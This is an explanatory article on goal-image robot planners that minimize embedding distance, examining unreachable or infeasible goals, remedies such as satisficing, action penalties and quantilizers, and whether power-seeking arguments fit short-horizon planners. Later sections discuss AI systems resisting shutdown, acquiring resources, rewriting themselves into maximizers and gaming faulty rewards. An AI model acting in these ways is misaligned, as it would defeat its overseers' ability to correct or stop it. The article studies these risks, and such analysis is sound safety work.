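# What latent-distance planners do when a goal is unreachable, infeasible or outside their training data

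## How planning by embedding distance works, and how a goal can be out of reach

A latent-distance planner is a program that controls a robot or a simulated agent by comparing images. The user supplies a goal image that shows how the scene should look at the end. A neural network called the encoder turns the goal image and the current camera frame into embeddings, which are vectors or grids of numbers that summarize what an image contains. A second network, the predictor, estimates the next frame's embedding from the current embedding and a proposed action. Together, the two networks form a world model. The planner tests many action sequences in this model and picks the one whose predicted outcome is closest to the goal's embedding.

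The method is attractive because a user can specify a new task with a photograph, without writing a reward function or demonstrating the task. Because any photograph can serve as a goal, the user can also supply one of something the robot cannot bring about, and the planner will still follow the rule "get as close as possible". Whether that leads to drastic approximations, harmless stalling or confident failure depends a good deal on the details of the planning loop.

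### One planning cycle of V-JEPA 2-AC

*V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) describes a planner of this kind, V-JEPA 2-AC, which Meta presented in June 2025 and tested on real robot arms. The team first trained an encoder on more than a million hours of internet video by hiding parts of each clip and having the network predict the features of the hidden parts. They then froze the encoder and trained a predictor of about 300 million parameters on less than 62 hours of video from Droid, a dataset of people steering a Franka tabletop arm by remote control. The encoder turns each frame into a 16 × 16 grid with 1,408 numbers in each cell, or about 360,000 in all. An action consists of seven numbers, which give the change in the gripper's position (three), orientation (three) and opening (one).

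The planner repeats the following cycle.

1. It encodes the current frame $x_k$ and the goal image $x_g$ with the same encoder $E$, which gives $z_k = E(x_k)$ and $z_g = E(x_g)$. It also reads the current pose of the gripper, $s_k$.
2. It samples candidate action sequences $\hat a_{1:T}$ from a Gaussian distribution. $T$, the number of steps in each sequence, is the rollout horizon.
3. For each candidate it runs the predictor $P$ forward, feeding every predicted embedding back in as input, until it has an estimate of the embedding $T$ steps ahead.
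4. It scores each candidate by the L1 distance between that estimate and the goal:

$$\mathcal{E}(\hat a_{1:T};\, z_k, s_k, z_g) = \lVert P(\hat a_{1:T};\, s_k, z_k) - z_g \rVert_1$$

5. It keeps the candidates with the lowest scores (the elites), computes their mean and variance, and samples a new batch from a Gaussian with that mean and variance. After several rounds the final mean is the plan. This search is the cross-entropy method (CEM).
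6. The arm carries out the first action of the plan. The camera takes a new frame, and the cycle starts again.

Engineers call the last step, acting on the start of a plan and then replanning from fresh observations, model-predictive control (MPC).

The L1 distance in the formula is the sum of the absolute differences between corresponding numbers over the whole grid, so cells that show the wall behind the table are weighted the same as cells that show the cup. Assran and colleagues call this score an energy. "Predicted cost" is a more general name that also makes clear the score is a forecast. Finding a plan's true cost requires executing the plan, encoding the frame the camera then records, and measuring the distance from that encoding to $z_g$.

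The planner's predictions can be inaccurate even on easy tasks. In one reaching test, the correct move was 10 cm along one axis, but the predicted cost was lowest for a move of about 5 cm in the same direction. Replanning compensates for such errors. In three reaching tests, the distance to the target fell at every step, and the gripper ended less than 4 cm away.

### Limits of the robot setup

In the reported comparison, the planner used a rollout horizon of one, so it compared single actions by the frame that would directly follow each. It ran ten rounds of 800 candidates, keeping the best ten each time. Computing one action took 16 seconds on a single RTX 4090 graphics card. Assran and colleagues write that longer horizons also worked reasonably well but took more time, and that a short horizon sufficed because their tasks were "relatively greedy".

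They also capped each action at a displacement of about 13 cm, because larger moves are relatively far from the training data. (The paper describes the cap as an L1 ball of radius 0.075, which read literally allows only 7.5 cm. The 13 cm figure fits a limit of 7.5 cm on each of the three axes, since $\sqrt{3} \times 7.5 \approx 13$.) The team justifies the cap on this statistical ground, not as a safety measure. The cap does keep each movement short, though 13 cm is enough to push a glass off a table.

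A planner that looks one move ahead has trouble with pick-and-place if it is given only a photograph of the final scene. If that photograph shows a cup across the table beside an empty gripper, closing the gripper on the cup may not make the scene look more like it. So the researchers supplied three goal images by hand: the object in the gripper, the object near its destination, and the object in place. The planner worked towards the first image for 4 steps, the second for 10 and the third for 4. Because the switches are timed, a planner whose gripper has missed the cup after four steps still moves on to the image of the cup held near its destination, which no single move can then match.

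The team ran each task ten times in each of two labs, neither of which appears in the training data. V-JEPA 2-AC succeeded in all of the reaching trials. It grasped a cup in 65% of attempts and a box in 25%, and it succeeded in 75% of the trials that required moving while holding either object. On pick-and-place, it succeeded in 80% of trials with the cup and 65% with the box. Octo, a policy that maps images directly to actions and that the team fine-tuned on the Droid recordings, succeeded in only 15% and 10% of those trials. V-JEPA 2-AC had a higher success rate on pick-and-place with the box than on grasping it, even though pick-and-place requires a grasp, so these rates aren't a reliable ranking of the tasks by difficulty.

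### DINO-WM and LeWorldModel

Much of the experimental work on failures uses two smaller planners with the same loop. One of them, *DINO-WM* (Zhou, Pan and colleagues, 2024), uses a frozen copy of DINOv2, a general-purpose image encoder, and trains a separate predictor for each of several simulated environments. It chooses actions to minimize the squared distance $\lVert \hat z_T - z_g \rVert^2$ between the predicted final embedding $\hat z_T$ and the goal embedding $z_g$. In the four environments with a pass-or-fail criterion, it succeeded in 90% to 98% of trials. One of these environments, which will reappear often, is Push-T, where the agent must push a T-shaped block into a target position.

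Zhou and colleagues also compared success rates with and without replanning. When the agent executed a whole plan without taking new observations, it succeeded 80% of the time in a maze, 74% in a two-room environment with a door, and 86% on Push-T. With replanning, the rates were 98%, 96% and 90%.

Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, trained an encoder and predictor together from raw pixels. Their model, LeWM, has 15 million parameters and compresses each frame into 192 numbers, which makes its planning up to 48 times faster than DINO-WM's. With joint training, the encoder could learn to map all images to nearly the same point, which would make prediction trivially accurate and every goal appear almost reached. A second term in the training objective prevents this by keeping the embeddings spread out.

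| | V-JEPA 2-AC | DINO-WM | LeWM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main tests | Franka arms in two labs | six simulated environments | four simulated environments |
| Embedding of one frame | 16 × 16 × 1,408 | 14 × 14 × 384 | 192 |
| Distance to the goal | L1 | squared L2 | squared L2 |
| Rollout horizon | 1 step | adjustable | 5 steps (25 simulator steps) |
| Executed before replanning | first action | first *k* actions | the whole plan |

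The last row matters because a planner keeps acting on a bad forecast until it observes the scene again. LeWM takes 25 simulator steps between observations. In three of its four environments the agent had 50 steps in total, enough for two plans. V-JEPA 2-AC observes the scene after every move, so a bad forecast affects fewer of its actions.

Terver, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *What Drives Success in Physical Planning with Joint-Embedding Predictive World Models?*, treat V-JEPA 2-AC and DINO-WM as members of one family with a single planning objective, which is the distance between predicted and goal embeddings plus an optional term for the robot's readings of its own body. After comparing four search methods and two distances, they recommend CEM and the L2 distance for both simulated navigation and real manipulation. However, Maes and colleagues point out that CEM can settle on a local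 optimum and is harder to apply with more action dimensions. A planner can therefore fail to reach a reachable goal even with a perfect world model.

### Five ways for a goal to be out of reach

The notion of a residual distance helps to keep the problem cases apart. Take every plan of length $T$ that the robot could execute from its present state $s$, and let $x(s, a_{1:T})$ be the frame that the camera would really record afterwards. The residual distance is the smallest true distance to the goal among these plans:

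$$\rho_T(s, g) = \min_{a_{1:T}} \lVert E(x(s, a_{1:T})) - z_g \rVert$$

It is close to zero for an ordinary goal within the horizon. Suppose a robot arm with a fixed camera works in a kitchen.

A user edits a photograph so that a mug hangs unsupported above the shelf. This state can never exist, so the residual distance stays above zero from every starting point and for every horizon, unless the encoder gives the impossible picture the same embedding as a possible one.

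Suppose the goal image is a picture the robot's own camera took before breakfast, showing a whole egg on the counter. The egg is now broken and in the pan. The picture shows an ordinary scene that existed an hour ago, but no sequence of actions leads back to it. Whether such a goal is feasible depends on what has already happened and on what the robot can do. For example, an arm without glue can't repair a broken plate, but an arm with glue perhaps could. The floating mug and the whole egg are both infeasible goals in the strict sense, since no actions can bring them about from the present state.

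Suppose instead that a spoon lies in a closed drawer and the goal image shows it on the table. The arm can reach this goal by opening the drawer, lifting the spoon out and putting it down. With a horizon of one, no available move brings the spoon into view, so $\rho_1$ is large even though $\rho_T$ falls to nearly zero once $T$ is large enough. Assran and colleagues note that prediction errors accumulate over a rollout and that the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially with its length, so raising $T$ also makes planning harder. Maes and colleagues list short horizons among the limitations of LeWM.

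Next, the user wants a cup on its coaster and photographs it with a phone from the far side of the table, with a hand still round the handle. The robot can put the cup there. Its fixed camera cannot record that photograph, because the viewpoint is wrong and because a gripper is not a hand. The residual distance stays above zero after the robot has done the job, so the task is feasible and the picture is not. (V-JEPA 2-AC is also sensitive to where the robot's own camera stands, a separate matter from the viewpoint of the goal image.)

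Finally, the goal image might show a folded towel when the predictor was trained on recordings of cups and boxes, with no cloth. This goal is out of distribution. It may well be reachable, with a residual distance near zero, but the encoder may represent the towel poorly, or the predictor may be wrong about how cloth moves. The plan with the lowest predicted distance to the goal may then end far from it.

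Whether a goal is unlike the training data depends on the model as much as on the goal, so the same goal in the same environment can resemble one model's training data but not another's. DINO-WM solved 92% of the test tasks when Zhou and colleagues trained it on 18,500 Push-T recordings, but 8% when they trained it on 200.

These cases overlap. The floating mug is impossible and probably also unlike anything in the training data. The phone photograph may be unlike the predictor's training data as well as impossible for the robot's camera to match. A phone picture of last week's unbroken vase shows a lost state from the wrong viewpoint. The remedies still differ. A longer horizon may get the spoon out of the drawer but does nothing for the egg, and retaking the picture with the robot's own camera fixes only the coaster case. An experiment on shifted cameras is therefore weak evidence about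 how a planner behaves when a goal has become physically impossible, and vice versa.

### No step asks whether the goal is feasible

A planner could test a goal at several points. It could compare the goal's embedding with those of known images before planning, reject the best plan if its predicted cost is too high, or stop when several rounds of acting have brought no progress. The three papers describe no such test. Zhou and colleagues run the CEM search until it succeeds or reaches a fixed number of iterations, and then the agent acts. V-JEPA 2-AC and LeWM also search for a set number of rounds and execute the result. Episodes end when the step budget or the schedule of goal images runs out, but those limits are the same for possible and impossible goals. Terver and colleagues say that planners in this family optimize "without theoretical guarantees on the feasibility of the plan". All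 of this applies to the published algorithms, and working code can always add a check.

The omission matters more because CEM uses predicted costs only to rank candidate plans. Adding 1,000 to every candidate's cost would leave the same ten selected, with the same mean and variance, so the arm would make the same move. An impossible goal may raise all the costs, but their overall level doesn't affect the action.

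Standard evaluations rarely expose this, because researchers choose goals that the agent can reach. Zhou and colleagues sampled Push-T targets to be feasible within 25 steps. Maes and colleagues took each goal from later in the recording that supplied the starting state, and give reachability as the reason. Assran and colleagues kept the camera in one place for all their robot experiments. The high success rates therefore describe performance on goals that a person or a sampling procedure had already screened for feasibility.

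Adding a cost threshold would take a few lines of code, since the lowest predicted cost is available at the end of every search. Choosing its value is harder, because a planner that looks one move ahead can predict a high cost for both the spoon in the drawer and the egg in the pan, even though it should give up on only one of them.

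## What minimizing distance prescribes when the goal cannot be reached

Suppose a planner has a perfect world model, which correctly predicts the latent distance to the goal under every plan, and its search always finds the plan that minimizes this distance. Any remaining bad behaviour then comes from the rule "get as close as possible".

Let $d(a)$ be the distance between the goal's embedding and the embedding of the frame that plan $a$ leads to. The planner carries out a plan whose $d(a)$ equals the residual distance $\rho$, whether $\rho$ is 0 or 0.9. It can choose to hold still only if no available movement would give a smaller distance. If the best available movement would reduce the distance by only 0.001, the planner makes that movement, however violent it is.

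### Why the distance carries no information about damage

The cost function has no term for broken objects, spilled liquids or excessive force. CEM ranks plans by latent distance alone, as *Supervise What Decides Success* (2026) notes, so damage can influence the choice only by changing the picture and, through it, the embedding. In *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum* (2026), the cost is the average squared difference over 256 image patches. A crack that altered the embedding of one patch would enter this average with a weight of 1/256. So would a patch in which the arm's shadow had moved. (Encoders of this type compute each patch's embedding with reference to the whole image, so a local change can spread, but it still ends up in the same sum.)

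When a goal is reachable, the goal image offers some protection against damage. Let $d_{\text{safe}}$ be the smallest distance that any harmless plan achieves, and $d_{\text{dam}}$ the smallest distance that any damaging plan achieves. The minimizer does damage whenever $d_{\text{dam}} < d_{\text{safe}}$. If the photograph shows an intact mug in a place the arm can reach safely, $d_{\text{safe}}$ is zero, so no damaging plan can achieve a smaller distance. If the goal is out of reach, both distances are normally above zero and either can be the smaller. Even for a reachable goal the protection is incomplete, because knocking over a vase outside the camera's view doesn't change the picture. An infeasible goal removes the protection even against damage the camera can see.

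Infeasibility also removes the reason for minimizing the distance. According to *World Model Control by Trajectory Reachability Metrics* (2026), minimizing the distance at the end of a plan is justified only when a lower distance implies a higher probability of reaching the goal. If the goal is infeasible, that probability is zero under every plan, so the planner can still rank plans by distance, but the ranking is unrelated to their chance of success.

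### A mug beyond the arm's reach

The following example is illustrative, and its numbers are invented. A robot arm holds a mug. The goal image shows the mug on a shelf that the arm can't reach, with the arm stretched out towards it. Three outcomes are available. (The last two columns only matter for the alternatives to minimization further on.)

| Outcome | Distance to the goal | Departure from rest | Share of the base distribution |
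|---|---|---|---|
| The arm does nothing | 0.50 | 0 | 80% |
| The arm copies the pose in the image, still holding the mug | 0.20 | 0.4 | 19% |
| The arm throws the mug at the shelf | 0.18 | 1.0 | 1% |

The residual distance is 0.18, so the minimizer throws the mug. The throw could score so well because the planner's forecast ends while the mug is still in the air near the shelf, a moment before it breaks. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026) uses a cost that would favour such a near miss even more. It scores a plan by its smallest cosine distance to the target at any point along the imagined trajectory, so a mug that flew past the shelf would keep the score of its closest moment even if the forecast went on to show it broken.

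This result depends on a margin of 0.02. If the throw had ended at a distance of 0.21 from the goal, the minimizer would have copied the pose instead, which is a harmless and slightly odd gesture. So nothing in the rule prevents a minimizer with an impossible goal from doing something drastic, but the formal argument doesn't show that it will. The outcome depends on which actions the arm has available and where the encoder happens to place their results.

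Replanning can postpone the throw without preventing it. Suppose the arm can throw only from the outstretched pose, so it copies the pose first. Holding still would now leave a distance of 0.20 and throwing would leave 0.18, so the next planning cycle selects the throw. Once the mug is broken on the floor, there may be no movement left that reduces the distance, and the arm stops, so a stalled arm may already have done damage.

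### Accepting a plan that is good enough

The minimizer gives up the safe pose for a gain of 0.02. One remedy is to accept a plan that is good enough instead of searching for the best one. The economist Herbert Simon argued in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) that people rarely have the information or the computing capacity to find the best option. In his model of how people decide, they set an "aspiration level" and accept an option that meets it. A year later he used the word "satisfice" for this.

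One of Simon's examples is a person selling a house who considers $15,000 an acceptable price. An offer of $25,000 would be better than one of $16,000, but offers may arrive one at a time, and the seller may have to answer each before seeing the next. In another example, chess, Simon estimated that sixteen moves from a mid-game position, eight by each player, allow about $10^{24}$ variations. By looking for a clearly good line instead of the best one, he had to examine fewer than 100 variations in each of two positions he tried.

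For the robot arm, the aspiration level becomes a maximum distance. Both the pose and the throw fall within a threshold of 0.25. Simon points out that his procedure does not guarantee that a satisfactory option exists or that there is only one. Where people examine options in sequence, he assumes that they take the first satisfactory one. A search that tried small movements first would therefore stop at the pose.

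CEM doesn't search in that way. An engineer could run CEM to the end and compare the winning plan with the threshold, but the winning plan is the throw, and its distance of 0.18 is below the threshold of 0.25, so the arm throws. A threshold at the end of a minimizing search rejects plans that are too far from the goal, but it doesn't stop the search from choosing a drastic plan over a gentle one that scores slightly worse. To satisfice in Simon's sense, the search has to end at the first acceptable plan, and safety then depends on the order in which it tries plans.

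A threshold of 0.10 accepts none of the three outcomes, so the fallback determines what the arm does. The arm throws the mug if the fallback is to take the best available plan, as it would without a threshold, and stays at rest if the fallback is to do nothing.

Simon suggested that people who find no satisfactory option may lower their aspirations or widen their search, and neither works well here. For the arm, lowering aspirations means raising the distance threshold from 0.10. If the threshold rises in steps of 0.01, the first plan to pass is the throw, at 0.18. Raising it gradually finds the same plan as minimizing distance directly, but more slowly. Widening the search means looking for options not yet considered, which Simon associates with more persistent people. When a goal is strictly infeasible, a wider search never finds a plan that reaches it, but may well find more plans that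 involve throwing.

Simon's treatment of several aims is more useful. For a person comparing jobs by salary, climate and prestige, Simon sets a separate aspiration level for each and calls a job satisfactory only if it meets all three. A planner could likewise require a distance below 0.25 and also limit the speed of any object that leaves the gripper. The throw would then fail the speed limit, however close it came to the goal image. The planner would need a separate measurement or prediction of that speed, because the embedding distance doesn't provide it.

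*Satisficing* (Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs, 2022), a review of more than 60 years of research, found that satisficing typically does worse than optimizing under risk, where the probabilities are known, but can be highly effective under uncertainty. Whether the standard objection holds, that satisficing gives up value for no good reason, therefore depends on what the decision-maker knows. A planner with a perfect model and a complete cost function would do better to optimize. In the mug example, though, the cost function leaves out whether the mug survives, so the last 0.02 of improvement isn't worth having.

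Choosing a threshold is also hard because successful runs can end far from the goal in embedding space. In *EpicWorldModel* (2026), successful episodes closed a median of 58.6% of the initial distance, so a threshold near zero would have classed many of them as failures. *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026) reports that states 80 and 300 units from a goal receive almost the same score, so no threshold can reliably separate them.

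*Aspiration-based non-maximizing AI agent designs* later replaced the threshold with a target. In the simplest case, its agents aim to make the expected value of some variable equal to a given number. In the mug example, an agent could meet a target of 0.25 for the expected distance gently, by copying the pose five times in six and otherwise doing nothing. A bad solution that also meets the target is to throw the mug 78% of the time and otherwise do nothing. The target removes the incentive to get as close as possible, but a further criterion is needed to choose between the two solutions.

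### Armstrong's argument that satisficers may become maximizers

Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, raised a different worry about satisficing. His satisficer is an agent that is content once its expected utility reaches a set level, and he supposes that it can modify itself. Writing $U$ for the utility, he starts from the inequality

$$\mathbb{E}[U \mid \text{an agent maximizes } U] \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}[U \mid \text{an agent satisfices } U]$$

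A maximizer always makes the decision with the highest expected utility, while a satisficer sometimes makes another. (Armstrong makes an exception for cases where other agents punish maximizers for being maximizers.) So if a satisficer has a complicated strategy for reaching its target, it could turn itself into a maximizer and let the maximizer carry out the strategy. This may be simpler for an agent that can easily rewrite itself. Armstrong concludes that satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximizers unless their designers can ban every variant of this self-modification.

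A commenter on the post gave an example in which the satisficer has to rewrite itself. Sally is a satisficer who wants an expected 9 paperclips. On a game show, she gets 8 if she loses a coin toss. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and if she refuses those, he offers her 10. She would accept the 9, so her expectation before the toss is $\tfrac{1}{2} \cdot 8 + \tfrac{1}{2} \cdot 9 = 8.5$, which is too low. If she became a maximizer, she would hold out for the 10, and her expectation would be exactly 9, which meets her target.

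Other commenters objected that an agent already above its threshold has no reason to change. Armstrong replied that becoming a maximizer would also satisfy the agent, so it might do either. That reply supports a weaker claim than the one in his title. In most situations, a satisficer could become a maximizer but has no reason to, and predicting whether it will requires knowing how it breaks ties. It has a reason only in cases like Sally's, where satisficing at each step misses a target that a better overall strategy would meet.

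Another objection is that Sally's utility could be defined to stop rising at 9 paperclips, in which case she would gain nothing by rewriting herself. Armstrong answered that such an agent is already a maximizer with a bounded utility function, and that the rest of the disagreement was about words. The choice of definition does affect behaviour, though. A $10^{-100}$ chance of $10^{101}$ paperclips has an expected value of 10, so it satisfies an agent that wants an expected 9, but it is almost worthless to an agent whose utility stops rising at 9.

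The argument applies only to an agent that can alter itself or build another agent. V-JEPA 2-AC can't do either, since its actions are small changes in the position, orientation and opening of a gripper. For the same reason, broader arguments that maximizers tend to acquire resources don't automatically apply to it. Its designers could still produce the combination that worried Armstrong by applying a threshold after a CEM search, because the part of the program that chooses the plan would already be a maximizer.

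### Penalizing departure from rest

A designer can also keep the minimization but add a penalty to the distance. Let $r(a)$ measure how far plan $a$ departs from doing nothing, and let the planner minimize $d(a) + \lambda\, r(a)$, where the weight $\lambda$ sets how much staying near rest matters. The departures in the table are 0 for doing nothing, 0.4 for the pose and 1.0 for the throw. With a weight of 0.1, the totals are 0.50, 0.24 and 0.28, so the arm copies the pose. With a weight of 1, they are 0.50, 0.60 and 1.18, so the arm stays at rest.

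The arm throws the mug if the weight is below about 0.033, copies the pose between that value and 0.75, and does nothing above 0.75. The middle range is this wide because throwing is assumed to count as a much larger departure than stretching out. If departure were measured by how far the joints turn, throwing with a flick of the wrist could easily count as the smaller one.

Embedding distance is the obvious candidate for measuring the departure, since the planner already computes it. It would fail here for a geometrical reason. Ordinary distances such as L1 and L2 obey the triangle inequality, so the embedding of the throw can lie at most $0.50 + 0.18 = 0.68$ from the embedding of the scene at rest. The value of 1.0 in the table is therefore impossible on this scale. The limit for the pose is 0.70, so the throw could even count as the smaller departure. The triangle inequality also implies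 that, for every plan,

$$d(a) + r(a) \;\geq\; d(a_0)$$

If the penalty has a weight of 1, no plan can score better than doing nothing, even when the goal is reachable. With any higher weight, doing nothing scores better than every plan that changes the embedding. A useful penalty has to measure something other than change in the embedding, such as force, speed or the number of objects disturbed.

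### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor proposed limiting optimization by adding randomness in a 2016 workshop paper, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) summarizes in its announcement *New paper* (2015). Her quantilizer starts from a base distribution over actions, such as those a human would be likely to take. It ranks the actions by expected utility, keeps the top fraction $q$ of the probability, and picks at random from those.

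In the mug example, the base distribution consists of 80% rest, 19% pose and 1% throw. The best 20% by distance contains only the throw and the pose. The quantilizer therefore throws the mug with probability $0.01 / 0.20 = 5\%$ and copies the pose with probability 95%.

In general, a quantilizer never picks an action more than $1/q$ times as often as the base distribution does (Carey, 2019, *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*). If an action does harm that the utility function leaves out, the expected harm is therefore at most $1/q$ times what the base distribution would cause, which is five times here. MIRI adds that quantilization does best among strategies that limit expected harm in this way. The designer doesn't have to list the possible harms in advance, which is an advantage over a penalty.

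Whether five times is acceptable depends on the harm. Suppose a broken mug counts as a loss of $B$, in the same units as distance. The quantilizer's expected total loss is about $0.199 + 0.05B$, compared with 0.50 for doing nothing, so the quantilizer is better when $B$ is below about 6. It is fine for a worthless mug, but doing nothing is clearly better if the mug is full of acid.

A quantilizer's behavior depends mostly on its base distribution. It never throws the mug if the base distribution doesn't include throwing. If the base distribution comes from recordings in which people only attempted tasks they could complete, it may contain hardly any examples of giving up. With a base distribution of 95% pose, 5% throw and no rest, the same quantilizer would throw the mug a quarter of the time. Taylor also showed that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. In the original example,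 an arm that drew again at each of ten replanning steps, with the same options every time, would have about a 40% chance of throwing the mug at least once.

Carey also worked out when the guarantee holds. He splits the designer's true aim into an explicit reward and an implicit one that covers everything the designer left out. Quantilization has the best guarantee if the implicit reward has an upper limit, as with the mug, where the omitted consideration can only make a plan worse. If the implicit reward has only a lower limit, either pure imitation or pure optimization has the best guarantee. If it has neither limit, only pure imitation has a guarantee.

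He then tested quantilizers in three simulated tasks with deliberately faulty rewards. In one, a hopping robot earned reward for leaning forward when the real aim was to travel. In another, a pinball game, the agent could score by trapping the ball between two bumpers. The quantilizers learned from the best-scoring part of a set of human demonstrations, and they did better on the true aim than optimizers in all three tasks. On the hopping robot, the strictest quantilizer also clearly beat plain imitation of all the demonstrations. But quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two tasks, including pinball, the only task where the theoretical guarantee applied. One possible reason is that the trained networks only approximate the distribution the theory assumes.

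Quantilization also offers an answer to Armstrong's point that building a maximizer may be a good way to satisfice. It isn't necessarily a good way to quantilize, because a quantilizer will rarely or never hand control to a maximizer if the base distribution gives that action very low probability.

The CEM search in V-JEPA 2-AC superficially resembles a quantilizer because each round keeps the best 10 of 800 random candidates. One round, followed by a random choice among the ten, would be roughly a quantilizer with $q = 1/80$. But the planner runs ten rounds, each starting from the results of the last. Even if each round could make a movement at most 80 times more likely, ten rounds could make it $80^{10}$, or about $10^{19}$, times more likely, which is no limit in practice. The starting distribution is also a Gaussian over gripper movements and doesn't describe what a careful person would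 do.

### Stopping rules in published planners

The published descriptions of goal-image planners give simpler stopping rules than any of these. *Slot-JEPA* (2026) limits each attempt in its robot-arm tests to 100 MPC steps. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* ends an episode when the task succeeds or after 200 environment actions (100 control steps). The planner in *Toward Physically Grounded JEPA World Models for Goal-Conditioned Robotic Planning* (2026) carries out its plan and replans until it reaches the goal or uses up its interaction budget.

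If the goal is infeasible, the episode ends only when the budget runs out. In the mug example, the planner falls back on the best available plan at every step until then. The budget limits how long the arm can keep trying, but it may not prevent a throw, which takes only a step or two. Success is also easier to detect in a simulator, which can check object positions directly, than on a real table, where someone has to build the check.

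*InJePA* (2026), which describes a planner for navigating to the place shown in an image, is a partial exception because its agent can choose to stop as well as move forward and turn left or right. In this kind of task, however, stopping usually means that the agent has arrived. The agent needs a different signal to indicate that it can't reach the goal, and a learned estimate of reachability is one candidate.

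Standard tests give designers little reason to add a way for the planner to give up. When goals are reachable by construction, as in *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models* (2026), a planner gains nothing from being able to give up and scores lower if it does so by mistake.

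## Whether the argument that maximizers take drastic action fits short-horizon planners

A well-known argument predicts that systems that maximize an objective will take drastic actions, such as resisting shutdown and seizing resources. The argument was developed for very capable agents with long-range goals. A planner that looks one to five steps ahead also maximizes an objective, but it lacks most of the other features the argument assumes, so each premise needs checking separately.

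### The argument from useful intermediate goals

Omohundro (2008) argued in *The basic AI drives* that harmless goals don't make an AI system harmless. Unless its designers take special precautions, he expects a chess-playing robot to resist being turned off, break into other machines, copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. Nobody has to program this behaviour, because a robot that is switched off wins no games and one with more computing power probably wins more. He called such tendencies drives, meaning that they appear "unless explicitly counteracted". In the transcript of a talk with the same title, posted in 2009, he added that almost every sufficiently powerful system would converge on one architecture through learning and self-improvement.

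Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, turned the idea into a general thesis that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain intermediate goals, because these raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals. He discusses five: self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, cognitive enhancement, better technology, and resources. He avoids the word "drive" because it suggests a psychological urge, and people can have good reasons to do something, such as filing a tax return, without feeling an urge to do it.

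Bostrom's argument for self-preservation assumes that the agent's final goal "extends some way into the future". If the agent still exists later, it can act then to promote the goal, so it has a reason now to stay in existence. He also accepts that an agent with a very high discount rate, which gives little weight to later benefits, may not bother to develop a technology. He thinks ordinary exponential discounting wouldn't stop an agent from expanding, because it reduces the present weight of a future expansion's drawbacks along with its benefits. A fixed rollout is stricter than exponential discounting because it gives no weight to anything that happens after its last step.

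A modest goal doesn't automatically prevent drastic action. Bostrom imagines an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can still use extra resources to check and recheck that there are 32 and that they meet the specifications. If its doubt starts at 1% and each test halves it, ten tests bring it down to about 0.001%, and an eleventh still has some value. The agent goes on testing, and gathering resources for more tests, as long as no other action has a higher expected utility. This depends on the extra tests not using up anything the agent values.

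Gallow disputes the thesis in *Instrumental Divergence*, which uses decision theory to examine what an agent with randomly selected desires would tend to choose. He found biases towards choices that leave less to chance and towards preserving the agent's desires, but he doesn't think such an agent is more likely than not to promote its own survival or acquire resources.

### What the power-seeking theorems assume about time

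Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved a version of the argument for Markov decision processes. In these models, an agent moves among a finite number of states and receives a reward in each. A reward $t$ steps ahead counts $\gamma^t$ times as much as an immediate one, where the discount rate $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. Let $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ be the most discounted reward that the agent can expect from state $s$ if the reward function is $R$. The power of a state is then an average over many reward functions, leaving out the reward for the state the agent is already in:

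$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_R\big[\,V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\,\big]$$

The theorems are about which actions are optimal for "most" reward functions, where "most" has a technical meaning. Any reward function can be rearranged by assigning the same rewards to the states in a different order. One action tends to be optimal over another if, for every reward function, it is better in at least as many of these rearrangements as it is worse in. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers don't choose among rearrangements at random, since they try to specify a good reward.

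One result is that keeping options open tends to be optimal. If the futures available after one action include a copy of those available after another, the first action tends to be better. This holds at every discount rate, but the required symmetries are hard to satisfy. A second result covers many more environments but assumes $\gamma = 1$, where only the average reward over an endless future counts. Agents then tend to end up wherever more long-run outcomes are available, so they tend to avoid shutdown, which is a single outcome. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Pac-Man that has no score. Going left leads to a ghost and one final screen, while the other directions leave thousands of long-run outcomes available.

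At the other extreme, $\gamma = 0$, an optimal agent maximizes only the reward of the next state. If the rewards are independent draws from one distribution, a dead end is as likely to be the best next state as a junction with many exits. A planner with a rollout horizon of one also maximizes only the next state's reward, which is the negative distance to the goal.

Slightly longer rollouts bring back a small version of the effect. Suppose a planner looks two steps ahead, and its first move can lead either to a state with one successor or to a state with three. If each of the four end states is equally likely to be the closest to the goal, moving to the state with three successors is best three times out of four. But this is a preference for options that exist within two steps, which is very different from acquiring resources.

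Turner and colleagues caution that their theorems concern optimal behaviour in finite, fully observable environments, whereas learned behaviour is rarely optimal and many real tasks are only partly observable. The action that leads to more power is also not always optimal for most reward functions. In one of their small environments, one action leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and the other to a state with a power of 2/3, but the first is optimal for only a third of randomly drawn reward functions.

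### Five premises, tested on a latent-distance planner

For the argument to apply to a planner that minimizes embedding distance at the end of a fixed rollout, five things have to be true:

1. There is always some distance left to reduce.
2. Preparatory steps pay off within the rollout.
3. The world model represents the drastic options.
4. The search finds them.
5. Nothing else in the objective rules them out.

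With an infeasible goal, the first premise holds in the sense that the distance never reaches zero. The distance can still reach a minimum, the residual distance, that no further effort lowers. In practice, camera noise and changes in the light keep the measured distance above zero even when the goal is reachable, so there is still something to reduce.

Bostrom's paperclip agent also keeps going because it is never quite certain that it has reached its goal. That reason doesn't apply to V-JEPA 2-AC, DINO-WM and LeWM, because their predictors give one predicted embedding for each plan and the cost has no term for uncertainty. The planner may make endless small adjustments to a cup that is already in place, but checking the cup again doesn't lower the cost.

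A short horizon matters most for the second premise. Suppose someone is going to switch the arm off in a minute, and the arm could prevent this by pushing the switch out of the person's reach. Pushing the switch doesn't make the scene look more like the goal image, and its benefit, extra time to work, comes only a minute later. V-JEPA 2-AC has a horizon of one step, so pushing the switch doesn't improve the plan's score. More generally, if a preparation takes $m$ steps and has no benefit of its own, the rollout needs at least $m+1$ steps for the later benefit to affect the planner's choice.

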